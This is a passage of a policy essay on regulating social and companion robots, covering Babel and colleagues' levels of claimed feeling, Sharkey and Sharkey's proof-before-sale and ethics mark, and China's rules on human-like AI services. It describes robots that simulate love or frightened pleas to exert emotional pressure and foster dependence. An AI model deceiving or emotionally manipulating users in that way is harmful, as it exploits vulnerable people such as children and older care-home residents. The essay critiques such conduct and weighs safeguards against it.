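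The levels also don't measure the quality of advice. A level 1 robot could tell the resident that it is only a machine and that its program recommends a nap. That statement would be more honest about the robot's nature than the frightened plea at level 3, but far more dangerous. The framework therefore suits harms from simulated feeling, such as dependence and emotional pressure, better than harms from people overrating a robot's judgment.

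The framework may also be too lenient when a robot corrects itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum makes a level 3 claim, but Babel and colleagues would return it to level 1 if it added that it was joking and can't really love things. The Pepper and Character.AI cases suggest that people can know a machine can't love and still stay attached to it. Babel and colleagues also acknowledge that a tutor or companion may be less effective if it keeps denying any agency. They call the framework a preliminary draft and want research on what people find acceptable.

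### Proof before sale

Sharkey and Sharkey would shift the burden of proof to manufacturers and sellers, who, like drug companies, would have to provide evidence that a particular use of a robot causes no psychological harm and infringes no human rights. Sensitive uses, those involving babies, young children or vulnerable older people, would be prohibited unless the firm had convincing evidence of a benefit to wellbeing.

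Testing robots before anyone relies on them covers more kinds of harm than a notice does, because testers can examine attachment, privacy and bad decisions. It need not deprive people of comforting robots. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a randomised controlled trial as evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health and wellbeing of vulnerable users, so Paro might well pass.

To be 95% confident that a childminding robot misses fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000, testers would have to stage about 3,000 independent hazards without the robot missing any. A large company could afford to do this with a dummy in place of a child, but a small one might not. The tests would also have to include unusual hazards, because testers could not learn from 3,000 scenes with scissors whether the robot would notice a child putting a knitting needle in a wall socket.

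Nobody could ethically leave babies with robots for long periods to see what happens, so the evidence needed to lift a default prohibition on that use could not be obtained. The prohibition would amount to a permanent ban. That seems right for a robot that replaces parents, because babies do so badly without human care, but it might also rule out a modest use that would have helped an exhausted mother.

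The drug comparison is also weak because a software update can change a robot after its approval. China's measures partly address this. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must assess a service's safety and report the assessment to the authorities before launching the service, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover, among other things, how well providers identify users in extreme situations. But providers assess their own services and don't have to show that anyone benefits. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

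Sharkey and Sharkey also propose a quality mark for robots that have passed ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics had piloted an assessment for such a mark, based on security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability, transparency and wellbeing. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest adding the risks of deception. A mark would help a care-home manager who can't test robots herself, but a family that saw an "ethical" mark on a robot with good data security might conclude that the robot has good moral judgment, which is the false belief the mark is meant to prevent. A mark that listed the tasks the robot had passed would be safer.

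### Keeping robots out of some jobs

Amanda Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of roles that require moral understanding, a remedy that doesn't depend on correcting anyone's beliefs. If a school may not let a robot decide which children have behaved badly, it matters much less that an official overrates the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey also want limits on advertising that exaggerates what robots can do. Those limits would make such officials less likely to want a robot.

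China's measures ban providers from offering virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, and require a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other human-like services. Elderly users face no such ban, so they can still have the comfort of a virtual companion, along with its risks. Providers must give them guidance and prominent warnings, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and safeguard their legal rights. The ban is aimed at attachment. A homework chatbot that also tells a boy whether he should report a friend for cheating would probably fall outside the measures, because it is an educational service, as long as it offered no continuing emotional interaction.

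Limits on the roles robots may fill do the most harm where the alternative is worse help or none. A care home resident with advanced dementia might do better by following a robot's guidance than by deciding alone, and an understaffed home may have nobody to replace the robot at night. Banning the robot there would protect her only if the home also hired someone.

Such limits are also hard to enforce, because people give machines new roles without announcing it. A care home may buy a robot to play music and talk about the weather. If a resident with a headache asks it one night whether she should bother the nurse, and it answers, it is being used to give advice about her care, which nobody intended.
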